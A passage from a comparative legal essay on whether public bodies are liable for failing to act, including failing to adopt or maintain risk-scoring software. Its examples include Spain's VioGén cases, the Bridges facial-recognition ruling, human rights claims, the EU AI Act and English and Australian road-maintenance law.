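The Spanish constitution entitles people to compensation for harm that results from the functioning of public services. Under a 2015 law, this applies whether the service functioned normally or abnormally. The service must have caused the claimant a loss that she had no legal duty to bear. Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, notes that the law does not require fault, although judges have sometimes required it indirectly.

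Spain's courts are also the only ones here that have dealt with something close to the police example. Since 2007, most Spanish police have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and a formula rates the risk of another attack at one of five levels. The level determines how much protection the police provide.

On 17 September 2016 a woman near Seville reported her husband to the Civil Guard, a national police force. VioGén gave her the lowest rating, "no apreciado", meaning no risk detected. A judge refused her a protection order, and about a month later her husband killed her. The court record conceals her name, but the facts match the case of Stefany González Escarraman, described in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). According to that report, the judge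 cited the VioGén rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record.

Her parents and two young sons claimed about €376,000 from the state. In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against the central government, awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each son, or €180,000 in all. It reduced the sums partly because the state had caused the death only indirectly. Magro Servet (2021) quotes the judgment at length in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*.

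The court found that the overall assessment of her risk was inadequate, but did not hold that the formula was defective. VioGén calculates a rating from the officers' answers, and officers can raise the rating but not lower it. The court endorsed a dissent from the Council of State, the government's advisory body, whose majority had recommended rejecting the claim. The dissent cited a medical report of the woman's injuries, an earlier complaint about threats with a knife, and a witness the officers had not followed up. Five days after she made her report, the husband burst into a council office where she was asking for help. The Civil Guard was in contact with that office six days before her death but never reassessed the risk.

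The rating mattered because it left the woman with minimal police protection and gave misleading information to the judge who refused the protection order, though it did not bind the judge. The family did not sue over the judge's decision, which would have required a separate procedure.

García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres*, say that nobody outside the government can tell whether the formula also went wrong, because its workings are secret. This makes no difference to compensation, since the interior ministry is responsible for both the software and the officers. Even if an English claimant could establish a duty of care, she would still have to identify someone behind the software who was careless.

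One Spanish case involved outdated software. VioGén rated Itziar Prats's risk as low, and eight months after she complained to the police, her former partner killed their two daughters. A 2021 Council of State opinion found a chain of errors by the police, the courts and the system, and stressed that the police had not used a newer version of VioGén that existed. The state agreed to pay compensation. Since there were several other errors, the case does not show that failing to update software would be enough on its own to win compensation.

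The killings are also poor evidence of how accurate VioGén is. The New York Times found that 55 of 98 women who were later killed (56 per cent) had been rated at negligible or low risk, but 83 per cent of women in active cases have such ratings. If the ratings were worthless, the share among those killed would probably be closer to 83 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different years and women with high ratings receive more protection. Officers accept the rating about 95 per cent of the time, so their power to raise it is a weak safeguard.

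### Paying for part of the harm

Spanish claimants still have to prove causation, which is difficult when the complaint is that the police did too little. The Audiencia Nacional accepted that a higher rating might not have saved the woman. Molina Sánchez suggests compensating victims for the chance they lost, as Spanish courts already do in medical cases. Under her proposal, victims would receive nothing if proper protection had less than a 10 per cent chance of preventing the harm, and full damages if the chance was above 75 per cent. Between those figures, they would receive a share of the full damages equal to the chance. If the full damages were €300,000 and the chance was 40 per cent, the family would get €120,000. In England, a family would get nothing at 40 per cent, even if the police had owed them a duty.

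She hopes to calculate the chance from VioGén's own statistics, but her article with García Ortiz gives a reason for doubt. If police protect a woman with a high rating and nobody attacks her, the protection may have worked or she may never have been in danger. The data alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a precise percentage could give false confidence.

### Inaction or policy?

The table shows how the family in the police example would probably fare in each system.

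| Legal system | What mainly decides the claim | Software never adopted | Software not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Whether the police made matters worse | Fails | Usually fails |
| US federal government | Whether officials had a policy choice | Fails | Possible if they broke a binding rule and state law allows the claim |
| Canada | Whether it was core policy, and how close the relationship was | Usually fails | Possible |
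| New South Wales | The features of the relationship, and limits set by statute | Probably fails | Possible |
| South Africa | Whether the community would expect the state to pay | Uncertain | Realistic |
| Spain | Whether the public service caused the loss | Uncertain | Realistic |

English courts decide these cases by whether the public body acted or failed to act, and that distinction largely explains *DeShaney*. The federal exception and the Canadian immunity depend instead on the distinction between policy and its execution, and the New South Wales rule on allocating resources rests on a similar distinction. South African and Spanish judges can consider both distinctions, but neither settles the case.

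A claim that a public body should have adopted software will usually fail in both England and Canada. An English judge would treat the omission as a failure to help, and a Canadian judge would usually treat it as a policy decision. The two approaches are more likely to produce different results when a public body adopts software and then doesn't maintain it. Forgetting an update is inaction, which weighs against the claim in England, but it is hardly a policy decision, so the claim has a better chance in Canada.

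## What remedies replace a claim in negligence?

English law still has both remedies named in the old rule, a court order to do the work and a criminal charge. Later law added other routes, some of which lead to payment. The table lists the main routes in England for someone failed by a neglected AI system, or by the lack of one.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can achieve | Does the victim get money? |
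|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory order | Anyone with a sufficient interest | The body must perform its legal duty | No |
| Prosecution | Mainly public prosecutors | A fine or a prison sentence | Only if the judge orders the offender to pay |
| Inquest | A coroner | Findings about how someone died | No |
| Human rights claim | The victim, or close relatives after a death | A ruling that the body broke the law | Sometimes, usually a modest sum |
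| Data protection claim | The person the data describes | Compensation, or correction of the data | Yes, for loss or distress |
| Ombudsman | The person affected | A recommendation | Only if the body agrees |
| Compensation scheme | The government | Payments under set rules | Yes |

### Orders to act

A person who wants a mandatory order applies for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. She needs the court's permission and must normally apply within three months. She need not have suffered any injury, so campaign groups can often apply. But the judge can award damages only if the applicant could have won them in an ordinary claim, so judicial review does not let her avoid the limits on negligence claims.

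A court order works best when the law specifies exactly what the body must do. The homeless person in Lord Hoffmann's example cannot get damages, but he can ask a judge to order the council to house him. In *R (Imam) v Croydon* (2023), the council admitted that it had not provided the suitable housing it owed a disabled woman. The UK Supreme Court held that a shortage of money did not excuse the breach. A judge could consider the shortage when deciding whether to make an order, but the council had to explain why the judge should not make one.

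If an Act required a council to test its child-risk model every January and the council skipped a year, a judge could order the test. If the Act only required the council to protect children, a judge would not order it to buy software, because there are many other ways to protect children. If the Act only gave the council a power to buy software, a judge would normally do no more than tell it to reconsider a decision it had reached unlawfully, for instance by ignoring something the law required it to consider. The council could then lawfully make the same decision again.

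Judges can sometimes do more when the law requires a specific result. In 2015 the environmental law charity ClientEarth showed the UK Supreme Court that Britain was exceeding legal limits on nitrogen dioxide in the air. The court ordered the government to produce new plans by the end of the year, but left the choice of measures to ministers. ClientEarth had to return to court, and judges found later plans inadequate in 2016 and again in 2018.

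American federal courts apply a similar limit more explicitly. A federal statute lets them compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*. An environmental group wanted the federal Bureau of Land Management to protect parts of Utah from off-road vehicles. The law required the Bureau to keep this land suitable for preservation as wilderness.

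The group lost. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous court, held that a judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The Bureau had to achieve a result but could choose how, and a general complaint that it was not doing enough was too vague to enforce. Scalia traced this limit to mandamus. He gave the example of a law that required the telecommunications regulator to issue rules within six months. A judge could order the regulator to issue the rules but could not decide their content.

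The group also relied on the Bureau's plans for the land, one of which said officials would monitor vehicle use. According to ELR's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a summary for environmental lawyers, the Court treated the plans as guidelines rather than binding commitments. An American agency that promises in a policy document to monitor its AI model could argue that its promise is also only a guideline.

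In *The Shrinking Scope of Judicial Review*, Konrad criticises the decision for reading the statute too narrowly. The Court worried that judges would end up supervising the daily management of public land. ClientEarth's case suggests that a judge can enforce a result without such supervision, by ordering a plan. But air quality law expressly required a plan, so the order might have passed Scalia's test too. Whether anyone can force a public body to maintain an AI system therefore depends heavily on how lawmakers word the duty. A duty to publish an accuracy test by 1 March each year is much easier to enforce than a duty to keep the system accurate.

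### The bias check that nobody did

The best English example of judicial review over an omission involving AI concerns South Wales Police, the force sued in *Michael*. It used live facial recognition at about 50 events between May 2017 and April 2019, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). Cameras scanned perhaps 500,000 faces and compared them with a watchlist of a few hundred people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on any watchlist, had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff.

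One of Bridges's complaints was that the force had never found out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court thought the complaint unrealistic because Bridges did not allege that this software was biased and there was no evidence that it was.

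The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It said that the lower court had "put the cart before the horse", because the purpose of the duty is to make public bodies look for problems they do not yet know about. The duty requires a body to take reasonable steps when it makes decisions, but does not require those decisions to turn out well.

The force answered that an officer always checked the computer's matches, but the judges replied that people misidentify faces too. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but the police could not use the manufacturer's secrecy as an excuse because the duty was theirs. The force also said it was only running a trial. The judges thought a trial was, if anything, a particularly important time to gather the information.

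An officer reviewed 290 alerts and found no sign of bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5 per cent involved people he classed as white north European, leaving about three from other groups. The Court of Appeal pointed out that these figures could not show whether the system was biased, because the force did not know who else had walked past the cameras.

| People from other groups among those scanned | Their false-alert rate | Rate for white north Europeans |
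|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 in 1,500 (0.20%) | 205 in 98,500 (0.21%) |
| 300 | 3 in 300 (1.00%) | 205 in 99,700 (0.21%) |

The three false alerts are consistent with both no bias and an error rate nearly five times as high. The force had deleted the images of people who did not trigger an alert, to protect their privacy, so it would have needed a separate test to check for bias.

Bridges won on this point and on two others, about privacy and data protection. His only remedy was a declaration, a formal statement that the force had broken the law. Both sides agreed that nothing more was needed. The court did not order the force to test the software or pay him anything, and the Equality Act does not allow anyone to sue for damages over a breach of this duty. The National Physical Laboratory did later test the software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police, and published the results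 in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between racial groups or between the sexes at the setting the forces used, although differences appeared at looser settings.

The decision is useful to people worried about neglected systems because the equality duty continues for as long as a body uses the software. The force had assessed the technology only once, in April 2017. In *Norton*, by contrast, the group argued that the Bureau should consider updating its environmental assessment as vehicle use grew, and the Court held that this obligation had ended when the Bureau approved its plan.

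The equality duty also applies to decisions not to use AI. If a hospital rejected a diagnostic tool without considering that its current method misses more cancers in black patients, a patient group could seek judicial review. If the group won, the hospital would have to reconsider its decision but would not have to buy the tool.

### Prosecuting officials

A public officer who fails to act can be convicted of the common law offence of misconduct in public office. In *R v Dytham* (1979), a uniformed constable was standing about 30 yards from a club when men threw someone out and kicked him to death. The constable did nothing, then said he was going off duty and left. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, said that the neglect must be wilful and not merely inadvertent, and serious enough to call for condemnation and punishment. The maximum sentence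 is life imprisonment, but the constable was fined £150.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would replace this offence. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football supporters died. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters. The House of Commons passed the Bill unanimously in July 2026, according to the Associated Press report *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026). It was still before the House of Lords on 26 November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). ExecProsec's campaign page, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of a parliamentary vote.

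The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version that reached the Lords in July. It would create an offence of breaching a duty to prevent death or serious injury, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

- the official's job put her under a duty to prevent such harm, as the jobs of police officers and firefighters do
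- she knew, or ought to have known, that she had this duty
- she breached it by causing death or serious injury, or a significant risk of it, either intentionally or recklessly
- her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of her.

An official can commit the offence by failing to act, even if nobody is hurt. She is reckless if she is aware of a risk and takes it unreasonably. If the officer in charge of a police control room learns that the model ranking emergency calls has started putting stabbings last, and she leaves it running, she might commit the offence before anyone dies. The engineer who forgot to update the model almost certainly would not, because he was unaware of the risk and his job probably carries no such duty. Nor, in any ordinary case, would a chief constable who decided not to buy the model, since the Ministry of Justice says that the offence will not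 cover honest mistakes or finely balanced operational decisions.

The Bill's other new misconduct offence covers officials who use their position to gain a benefit or harm someone, when they know or ought to know that this is seriously improper. An official can use a position by failing to use a power, and the benefit can be a better reputation. The Wiltshire officer who closed an investigation to make his inbox look good behaved in roughly this way. The offence would not apply to his past conduct, though, and even if it did, a jury would have to find that conduct seriously improper.

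The new offences punish individuals, unlike the old indictment of a parish, and a conviction would not repair the software. The Bill would also prevent victims from prosecuting without a public prosecutor's consent.

A closer modern equivalent of the parish's fine is a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, in which a court can punish the body itself for exposing the public to risk. In 2014 a judge ordered the NHS trust that ran Stafford Hospital to pay the state a £200,000 fine after staff failed to give a diabetic patient insulin and she died.

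### After the crash on the A413

The deaths on the A413 led to an inquest and to misconduct findings against police officers, but neither gave Mrs Tindall any compensation. There was no prosecution, which is unsurprising because the officers' failure to deal with the ice looks more like incompetence than the constable's deliberate inaction in *Dytham*.

An inquest establishes who died, and when, where and how. The coroner cannot decide that a named person is liable. If the evidence reveals a continuing danger, the coroner must report it to someone who could act on it. That person has 56 days to reply but need not do what the coroner suggests. A family might learn from an inquest that a police force had not updated its software for three years, and could then use that fact in another claim.

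The Bill would make this easier by giving bereaved families, whatever their income, free legal representation at inquests involving public bodies, and by making it a crime to obstruct an inquest by withholding information. The duty to be open could also extend to a private company that sold a public body defective software. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of an event like the Post Office scandal, in which the faulty Horizon accounting system led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran post offices.

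### Damages for breaching human rights

The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public body to breach a person's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Unlike negligence law, it counts a failure to act as an act. Victims can sue for damages, normally within a year.

The test for failing to protect someone's life comes from the European Court of Human Rights in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The court held that the police breach the right to life if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone's criminal acts, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. This duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police. The Osman family failed to prove that the police should have recognised such a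 risk.

Several people who lost negligence claims have had more success with human rights claims. Four of the Bedfordshire children, whose council had left them with abusive parents, took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2001 the court held that the United Kingdom had failed to protect them from inhuman treatment and awarded them about £320,000 in total. In *Michael*, the Supreme Court let the family's claim under the right to life go to trial.

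*Commissioner of Police v DSD* (2018) extended this protection to cover careless investigations. John Worboys, a London taxi driver, drugged and sexually assaulted many of his passengers over several years. Two of them had gone to the police, who failed to follow up obvious evidence. The Supreme Court upheld awards to the two women of £22,250 and £19,000. Most of the justices held that serious mistakes in a particular case were enough to breach the women's rights, rejecting the police's argument that only a flawed system of investigation could do so.

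Causation is easier to prove in a human rights claim than in negligence. The Strasbourg court held in *E and Others v United Kingdom* (2002) that a claimant need only show that reasonable steps would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, even if they probably would not have prevented it, so a 30 per cent chance could be enough. But this would not help the patient whose hospital lacked cancer-detecting software, because ordinary medical carelessness does not breach the right to life.

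In the earlier example, a former partner kills a woman after she has gone to the police. If the software rated her at high risk and nobody looked at the rating, her family would have a strong argument that the police knew, or ought to have known, of the danger. Better information can increase what the police must do under *Osman*, unlike in negligence.

The harm need not be more likely than not. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), a hospital let a psychiatric patient go home for the weekend and she took her own life. An expert put the risk at about 5 per cent on the first day, rising to 20 per cent by the third. The Supreme Court held that this was a real and immediate risk, and her parents received £5,000 each. If a police model put 1,000 women each at a 10 per cent risk of a deadly attack, the force could not safely ignore them just because most would come to no harm. It could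 still argue that protecting all of them closely would be a disproportionate burden.

If outdated software had rated the murdered woman's risk as low, her family would have to show that the police should have seen the danger from other evidence, or that neglecting the software was itself a serious failing. If the police had never bought any software, *Kurt v Austria* (2021) would be an obstacle to the family's claim. In that case, a father had shot his eight-year-old son at school after his wife reported him for violence. The Strasbourg judges held by ten votes to seven that Austria had not breached the boy's right to life. They said that standardised checklists can make a risk assessment more complete, but that the police's assessment had been adequate without one. A force that assesses the danger properly is therefore unlikely to breach the right to life just because it lacks a particular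 tool.

Human rights damages are small compared with negligence damages for a serious injury, which can run to millions of pounds. Judges award them only when they think a declaration would not be enough, and they follow the levels set by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### Duties to monitor AI

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on public bodies that use "high-risk" systems. These include systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits, rank emergency calls, or help the police predict who may become a victim of crime. The body must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the body has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the regulator. Before first using most of these systems, the body must assess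 their effect on people's fundamental rights, and it must update that assessment when circumstances change.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems until as late as 2 December 2027. The original text allowed until August 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using.

National regulators enforce the Act. A person can complain to one, and can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system. Each country decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies. The Act does not give victims compensation, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The Act also does not require anyone to adopt AI, so it does not help a person harmed by the lack of a system.

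A new EU law on defective products fills part of the gap. It covers software released from 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and property damage without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, if supplying it was within its control. Someone injured by an unmaintained public system might therefore recover damages from the manufacturer. The claim would be much harder if the manufacturer issued the update but the public body never installed it. The law does not cover purely financial loss, such as the loss of a benefit that was wrongly stopped.

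In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but a senior official can waive the requirements. The instructions are an internal executive memorandum, so they give victims no right to damages. A judge who followed *Norton* might well refuse to enforce them too.

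The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Official policy requires government departments to publish records describing their important algorithmic tools, but it gives individuals no enforceable right. Data protection law gives them more, requiring organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and entitling people to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach.

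Data protection law could help someone whom a department pursues for a false debt because its computer holds an old income figure. Unlike negligence, it requires neither a duty of care nor a recognised psychiatric illness. But an outdated model may not breach the accuracy rule if all the facts it uses are correct. A low risk score is a prediction, and a department could say that it recorded the model's output accurately. The law does not help people harmed because a body never had a system, unless the body also mishandled their data.

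### Complaints and compensation schemes

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies free of charge. In England one ombudsman deals with councils and another with government departments and the NHS, although complaints about departments must go through a member of Parliament. Both look for maladministration, which includes delay, neglect and failing to follow a proper procedure. The inspection manual that did not help Ms Sintes in court, or a maintenance schedule that nobody followed, could therefore be good evidence in a complaint to an ombudsman.

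Ombudsmen can make recommendations, such as an apology, a change of procedure or a payment, but public bodies do not have to accept them. In March 2024 the ombudsman for government departments found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to women born in the 1950s about the rise in their pension age. She recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. In December the government accepted that the letters should have gone out 28 months earlier, and apologised, but refused to pay. It would have had to pay millions of women, and it said that most of them had known about the change.

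Governments sometimes set up compensation schemes after a scandal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a model trained on past cases to select claims for checking. In 2020 the Dutch government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The British government offers people whose convictions in the Post Office scandal have been quashed a choice between £600,000 and a full individual assessment. These sums are far larger than most human rights awards, but victims got them only after years of campaigning. People harmed because a hospital or police force did not buy software would find it harder to campaign, since most would never know that a better system could have helped them.

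Britain also has a permanent scheme for victims of violent crime, which pays whether or not the police were at fault. If a former partner kills a woman, her eligible relatives can receive £5,500 each for the bereavement, or £11,000 if there is only one, and her children can receive further payments until they are 18. These payments don't depend on whether the police had bought software, neglected it or switched it off. But because the money does not come from the police budget, the scheme gives a force no financial reason to maintain its systems. It also does not cover people harmed by floods or missed diagnoses.

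## What happened when lawmakers removed the rule for roads?

Roads are the closest thing to a test of making public bodies liable for failing to act. England ended road authorities' immunity from such claims by statute in the 1960s, and claims now cost its councils a small share of what they spend on roads. Australia's highest court ended the immunity there in 2001, but state parliaments soon restored much of it.

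### A duty with a defence

The Highways (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1961 abolished the immunity for unrepaired roads from 3 August 1964, which gave authorities three years to prepare. The current law is in the Highways Act 1980. Section 41 requires a highway authority, usually a council, to maintain its roads, and section 58 gives it a defence.

The injured person must first prove that the road was in disrepair, that this made it dangerous for ordinary traffic, and that the danger caused her accident. She does not have to prove carelessness, but the council escapes liability if it proves that it took reasonable care to keep that part of the road safe. Under section 58, in *Part IV Maintenance of Highways*, a judge must consider the type of road, its traffic, the appropriate standard of maintenance and whether the council knew or should have known of the danger. Hiring a competent contractor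 does not help the council unless it also proves that it gave proper instructions and the contractor followed them.

This reverses the burden of proof in negligence, so the council has to produce its own records.

Parliament removed the immunity only for disrepair. In 2000 the House of Lords held that ice did not count as disrepair, and Parliament responded by adding a duty to deal with snow and ice as far as reasonably practicable. Mrs Gorringe lost in 2004 because a missing road marking did not count as disrepair either.

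### Inspections, depths and records

Councils' usual defence is that they inspect regularly and set deadlines for repairing what the inspectors find. The Court of Appeal's *Demetrios Karpasitis v Hertfordshire County Council* (2025) shows how this defence can fail. In April 2020 Mr Karpasitis was cycling on a path beside the A10 when he moved onto the grass verge to overtake a jogger. He hit a hole about half a metre deep and fractured a vertebra.

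The council's system required an inspection of the path every six months. In a written statement, the contractor's inspector said that he had walked the path ten weeks before the accident and would have noticed such a hole. He said the walk took about ten minutes, but satellite tracking showed that his car had stopped only once along the A10, for three minutes. His report also matched the one he had written six months earlier, apart from the date and some reference numbers.

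The trial judge accepted that the inspection had taken place and dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The council's expert thought the ground had probably collapsed shortly before the accident because of burrowing animals or a rotting tree stump, so a proper inspection might have found nothing. But the council had to prove that it had taken reasonable care, and it could not show that anyone had inspected the verge since the previous August. Mr Karpasitis won damages, reduced by a third for his own carelessness.

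He had also sued in negligence because the council had put up no sign marking where the cycle path ended. The trial judge rejected that claim as a complaint about an omission, and the appeal judges did not need to consider it. The statute therefore gave him a remedy for the council's neglect that he might not have had under the law of negligence.

The courts also consider how often a council inspects its roads. York inspected a road once a year, although a national code recommended every three months. Local Government Lawyer reports that the council chose the longer interval purely because of its resources. The Court of Appeal held in 2011 that a lack of money was no defence. Pennock, in *Wilkinson lives on in Crawley*, explains how the court applied that decision six years later. Barnsley council received a report of a pothole at 4.20 on a Friday afternoon, and a man injured himself on it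 the next day. No inspector looked at it until Monday. At weekends the council responded only to reports from the emergency services, and two of the three judges held that this was unreasonable.

An inspection on Saturday might not have led to a repair in time, but that did not help Barnsley. Pennock, who represented the winning claimant in the York case, points out that a council loses the defence if it has not taken reasonable care, even if such care would not have prevented the accident. The patient whose hospital lacked cancer-detecting software is in a much weaker position, because she must prove that the software would probably have changed the outcome.

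Councils also set depths at which a hole needs repair. *Pedestrians on the carriageway*, by Kent County Council's solicitors, Weightmans, describes the case of a woman who tripped in a pothole 30 to 40 millimetres deep while walking her dog. Kent's threshold was 20 millimetres for pavements and 50 for roads. The road had no pavement, so she argued that the pavement threshold should apply. She lost at trial, and the High Court dismissed her appeal in 2026. The pothole was a third of the way across the road, and the judges expected pedestrians to keep to the edge. The trial judge also mentioned the cost of inspecting such roads to pavement standard, which was a mistake because resources are irrelevant to the defence, but it did not change the result.

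Claimants need good records too. In *Walsh v The Council of the Borough of Kirklees*, the trial judge accepted that a cyclist had hit a pothole and fallen. He still dismissed her claim because there was too little reliable evidence of the pothole's size or condition to show that it was dangerous.

Written procedures therefore matter far more here than they did in *Sintes*, where Tower Hamlets owed no duty of care despite its inspection manual. Section 41 imposes the duty, and the procedures help a judge decide whether the council did enough, though they do not settle the question. Hertfordshire's manual never treated a defect in a verge as urgent, but the trial judge still found the hole dangerous.

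### What the claims cost

Asphalt UK's *ALARM Survey 2026* (2026) found that local authorities in England and Wales received an average of 279 claims each over their roads in 2025/26, down from 410 the year before. Almost all concerned potholes. Altogether, authorities paid £15.9 million in compensation and spent another £15.1 million on staff to handle claims. This came to about £180,000 per authority, or 0.6 per cent of the average highway maintenance budget of £30.5 million.

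Councils reject most pothole claims. RAC's *Council pothole claims rise by 90% in three years* reports that councils in England, Scotland and Wales received 53,015 claims in 2024 and paid 13,832 of them, or 26 per cent. The average payment was £390. BBC figures in Auto Express' *Councils reject 75% of pothole claims* show that councils paid 24 per cent of claims over the five years to March 2025.

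Councils vary widely around these averages. Gloucestershire refused 99 per cent of its claims in 2024, while Bridgend paid all 52 it received. Devon County Council's *Pothole compensation claims* shows that Devon accepted 147 of 1,351 claims (11 per cent) in 2024/25. Good inspection records may explain some refusals, but the figures count councils' own decisions, not court judgments. A driver with a £390 repair bill may give up after a refusal even if she would have won in court, so the refusal rate overstates how often the section 58 defence would succeed.

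It is also unclear whether payouts are rising. The ALARM survey found that payouts fell 19 per cent in 2025/26, but Highways News' *FOI request suggests ‘9 in 10 pothole damage claims are rejected’* reports that they rose 30 per cent to nearly £20 million in 2025. The two counts cover different periods and may cover different councils.

On either count, claims over disrepair have not used up the road budget as Lord Hoffmann feared in *Gorringe*. But he was discussing claims about signs and markings, which might require longer trials. The totals also leave out what councils spend on inspections and repairs to protect themselves from claims. Much of that spending presumably makes roads safer, so it is not simply a cost of litigation.

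Liability has not been enough to keep the roads in good condition. According to a survey by Asphalt UK, authorities resurface a road once every 97 years on average, although the recommended interval is 10 to 20 years, and clearing the backlog of repairs would cost £18.62 billion. The survey comes from an industry that would benefit from more road spending, but councils supplied the data. Nobody knows what condition the roads would be in if the immunity had survived.

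Section 58 may even encourage poor maintenance, because a council can defend itself by finding and filling each dangerous hole while the road as a whole gets worse. Filling a pothole costs £93.79 on average as an urgent repair, compared with £63.11 as part of planned work. Tight budgets could also lead councils to rely on urgent repairs, even without any threat of litigation, so these prices do not prove that the law is to blame.

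### Australia changes its mind

*The Liability of Highway Authorities for Non-Feasance* (1981), a report by the Law Reform Commission of Western Australia, recommended that the state abolish the immunity, twenty years before Australia's judges did. Its main reason was the hardship the rule caused. In one Australian case, a truck crashed into a chasm in the road and two people died. The authority was not liable, even though it knew about the chasm, where two others had already died, and had done nothing to protect road users.

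The Commission also thought the distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance was unworkable. In two cases, a council had partly repaired an old wooden bridge that then gave way under a truck. One council was liable because its repairs had created a trap, but the other had only failed to make its bridge safe, so it was not liable. In New Zealand, four judges had split evenly over whether replacing a collapsed culvert with inadequate ones was misfeasance. The Commission added that a deliberate refusal to repair could be worse than a failed attempt. The rule might therefore tempt authorities to leave roads unrepaired, although the Commission had no evidence that any did.

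Supporters of the immunity made four main arguments:

- A local authority might have no power to close a dangerous road.
- Authorities, not judges, should decide how to divide limited funds.
- Compensation, insurance, extra safety work and administration would cost too much.
- Roads differ from every other public service.

The Law Reform Commission of Western Australia proposed a duty to take reasonable care, which an authority could meet by repairing a danger, putting up signs or barriers, or temporarily closing part of the road. Judges could consider the authority's resources, and the injured person would have to prove carelessness. The Commission expected the extra cost to be manageable but had little data. Over three years, 7 people had died and 288 had been injured in crashes blamed on road conditions, but nobody knew how many of those crashes were caused by an authority's neglect.

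The immunity remained part of Australian common law until *Brodie v Singleton Shire Council* in 2001. A truck had fallen through an old wooden bridge, and the High Court of Australia abolished the immunity by four votes to three. The majority held that road authorities must take reasonable steps to deal with dangers they know about or ought to discover, and that judges should take account of the authorities' limited money and competing priorities. Chief Justice Gleeson dissented because he thought such a change should be left to parliaments. In a case decided with *Brodie*, a woman who had tripped on an uneven footpath still lost, because pedestrians can be expected to watch for ordinary unevenness.

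State parliaments responded quickly, at a time when liability insurance was becoming expensive. South Australia restored the immunity for failures to maintain or repair roads. New South Wales made a road authority liable for not carrying out road work only if it had "actual knowledge" of the particular risk. In 2007 the state's Court of Appeal held that someone with authority to have a pothole repaired had to know about it, and that street sweepers' knowledge was not enough.

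Suppose a pothole opens on a busy road, nobody inspects the road for a year, and someone sues the council over the hole. In England, the council will probably lose, because it should have inspected the road and found the hole. In New South Wales, the council will win if nobody told the right official about it, so a council there could reduce its liability by inspecting less.

| Law | Who must prove care or carelessness? | Can an authority lose if it should have known of the danger but did not? | Can it rely on a tight budget? |
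|---|---|---|---|
| England | The authority proves care | Yes | No |
| Western Australian proposal of 1981 | The injured person proves carelessness | Yes | Yes |
| New South Wales | The injured person proves carelessness | No | Yes |

Gibraltar kept the old rule because the English statute that abolished it did not apply there. Gibraltar's law adopted the common law "from time to time in force in England", so Mrs Edery and Mrs Almeda argued that the immunity had ended there too when England abolished it. The Gibraltar Court of Appeal disagreed in 2001, because the Westminster Parliament could not change the common law of other territories without their assent.

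### From potholes to every public body

The English experience shows that courts can handle claims over inaction when a statute sets a clear duty and the public body keeps records of its work. But it is a poor guide to what such claims would cost elsewhere. A surveyor can measure a pothole, and many claims are for a few hundred pounds of damage to a car. When a social worker fails to protect a child, the harm can last a lifetime, and the social worker may have faced a difficult judgment with no agreed standard. Section 41 also covers only the upkeep of existing roads, not a council's failure to build one, so the figures are little help in predicting claims over services that a public body never provided.

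In 2008 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a single set of rules for public bodies generally. A person harmed by a "truly public" activity would have had to show "serious fault". According to a hostile summary in the archive of ODG, an academic mailing list, the proposal would also have dropped the distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance and allowed claims for purely financial loss. *Administrative Redress* (Cornford, 2009) discusses a further condition, about whether the law the body broke was meant to benefit the claimant.

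The proposal would have helped some claimants and harmed others. The children abused after the Wiltshire officer closed his investigation might have won, because his fault was serious and it would no longer have mattered that he had only failed to act. But Mrs Robinson, whom the police knocked over in Huddersfield, might have lost if a judge thought the officers' mistakes were merely careless.

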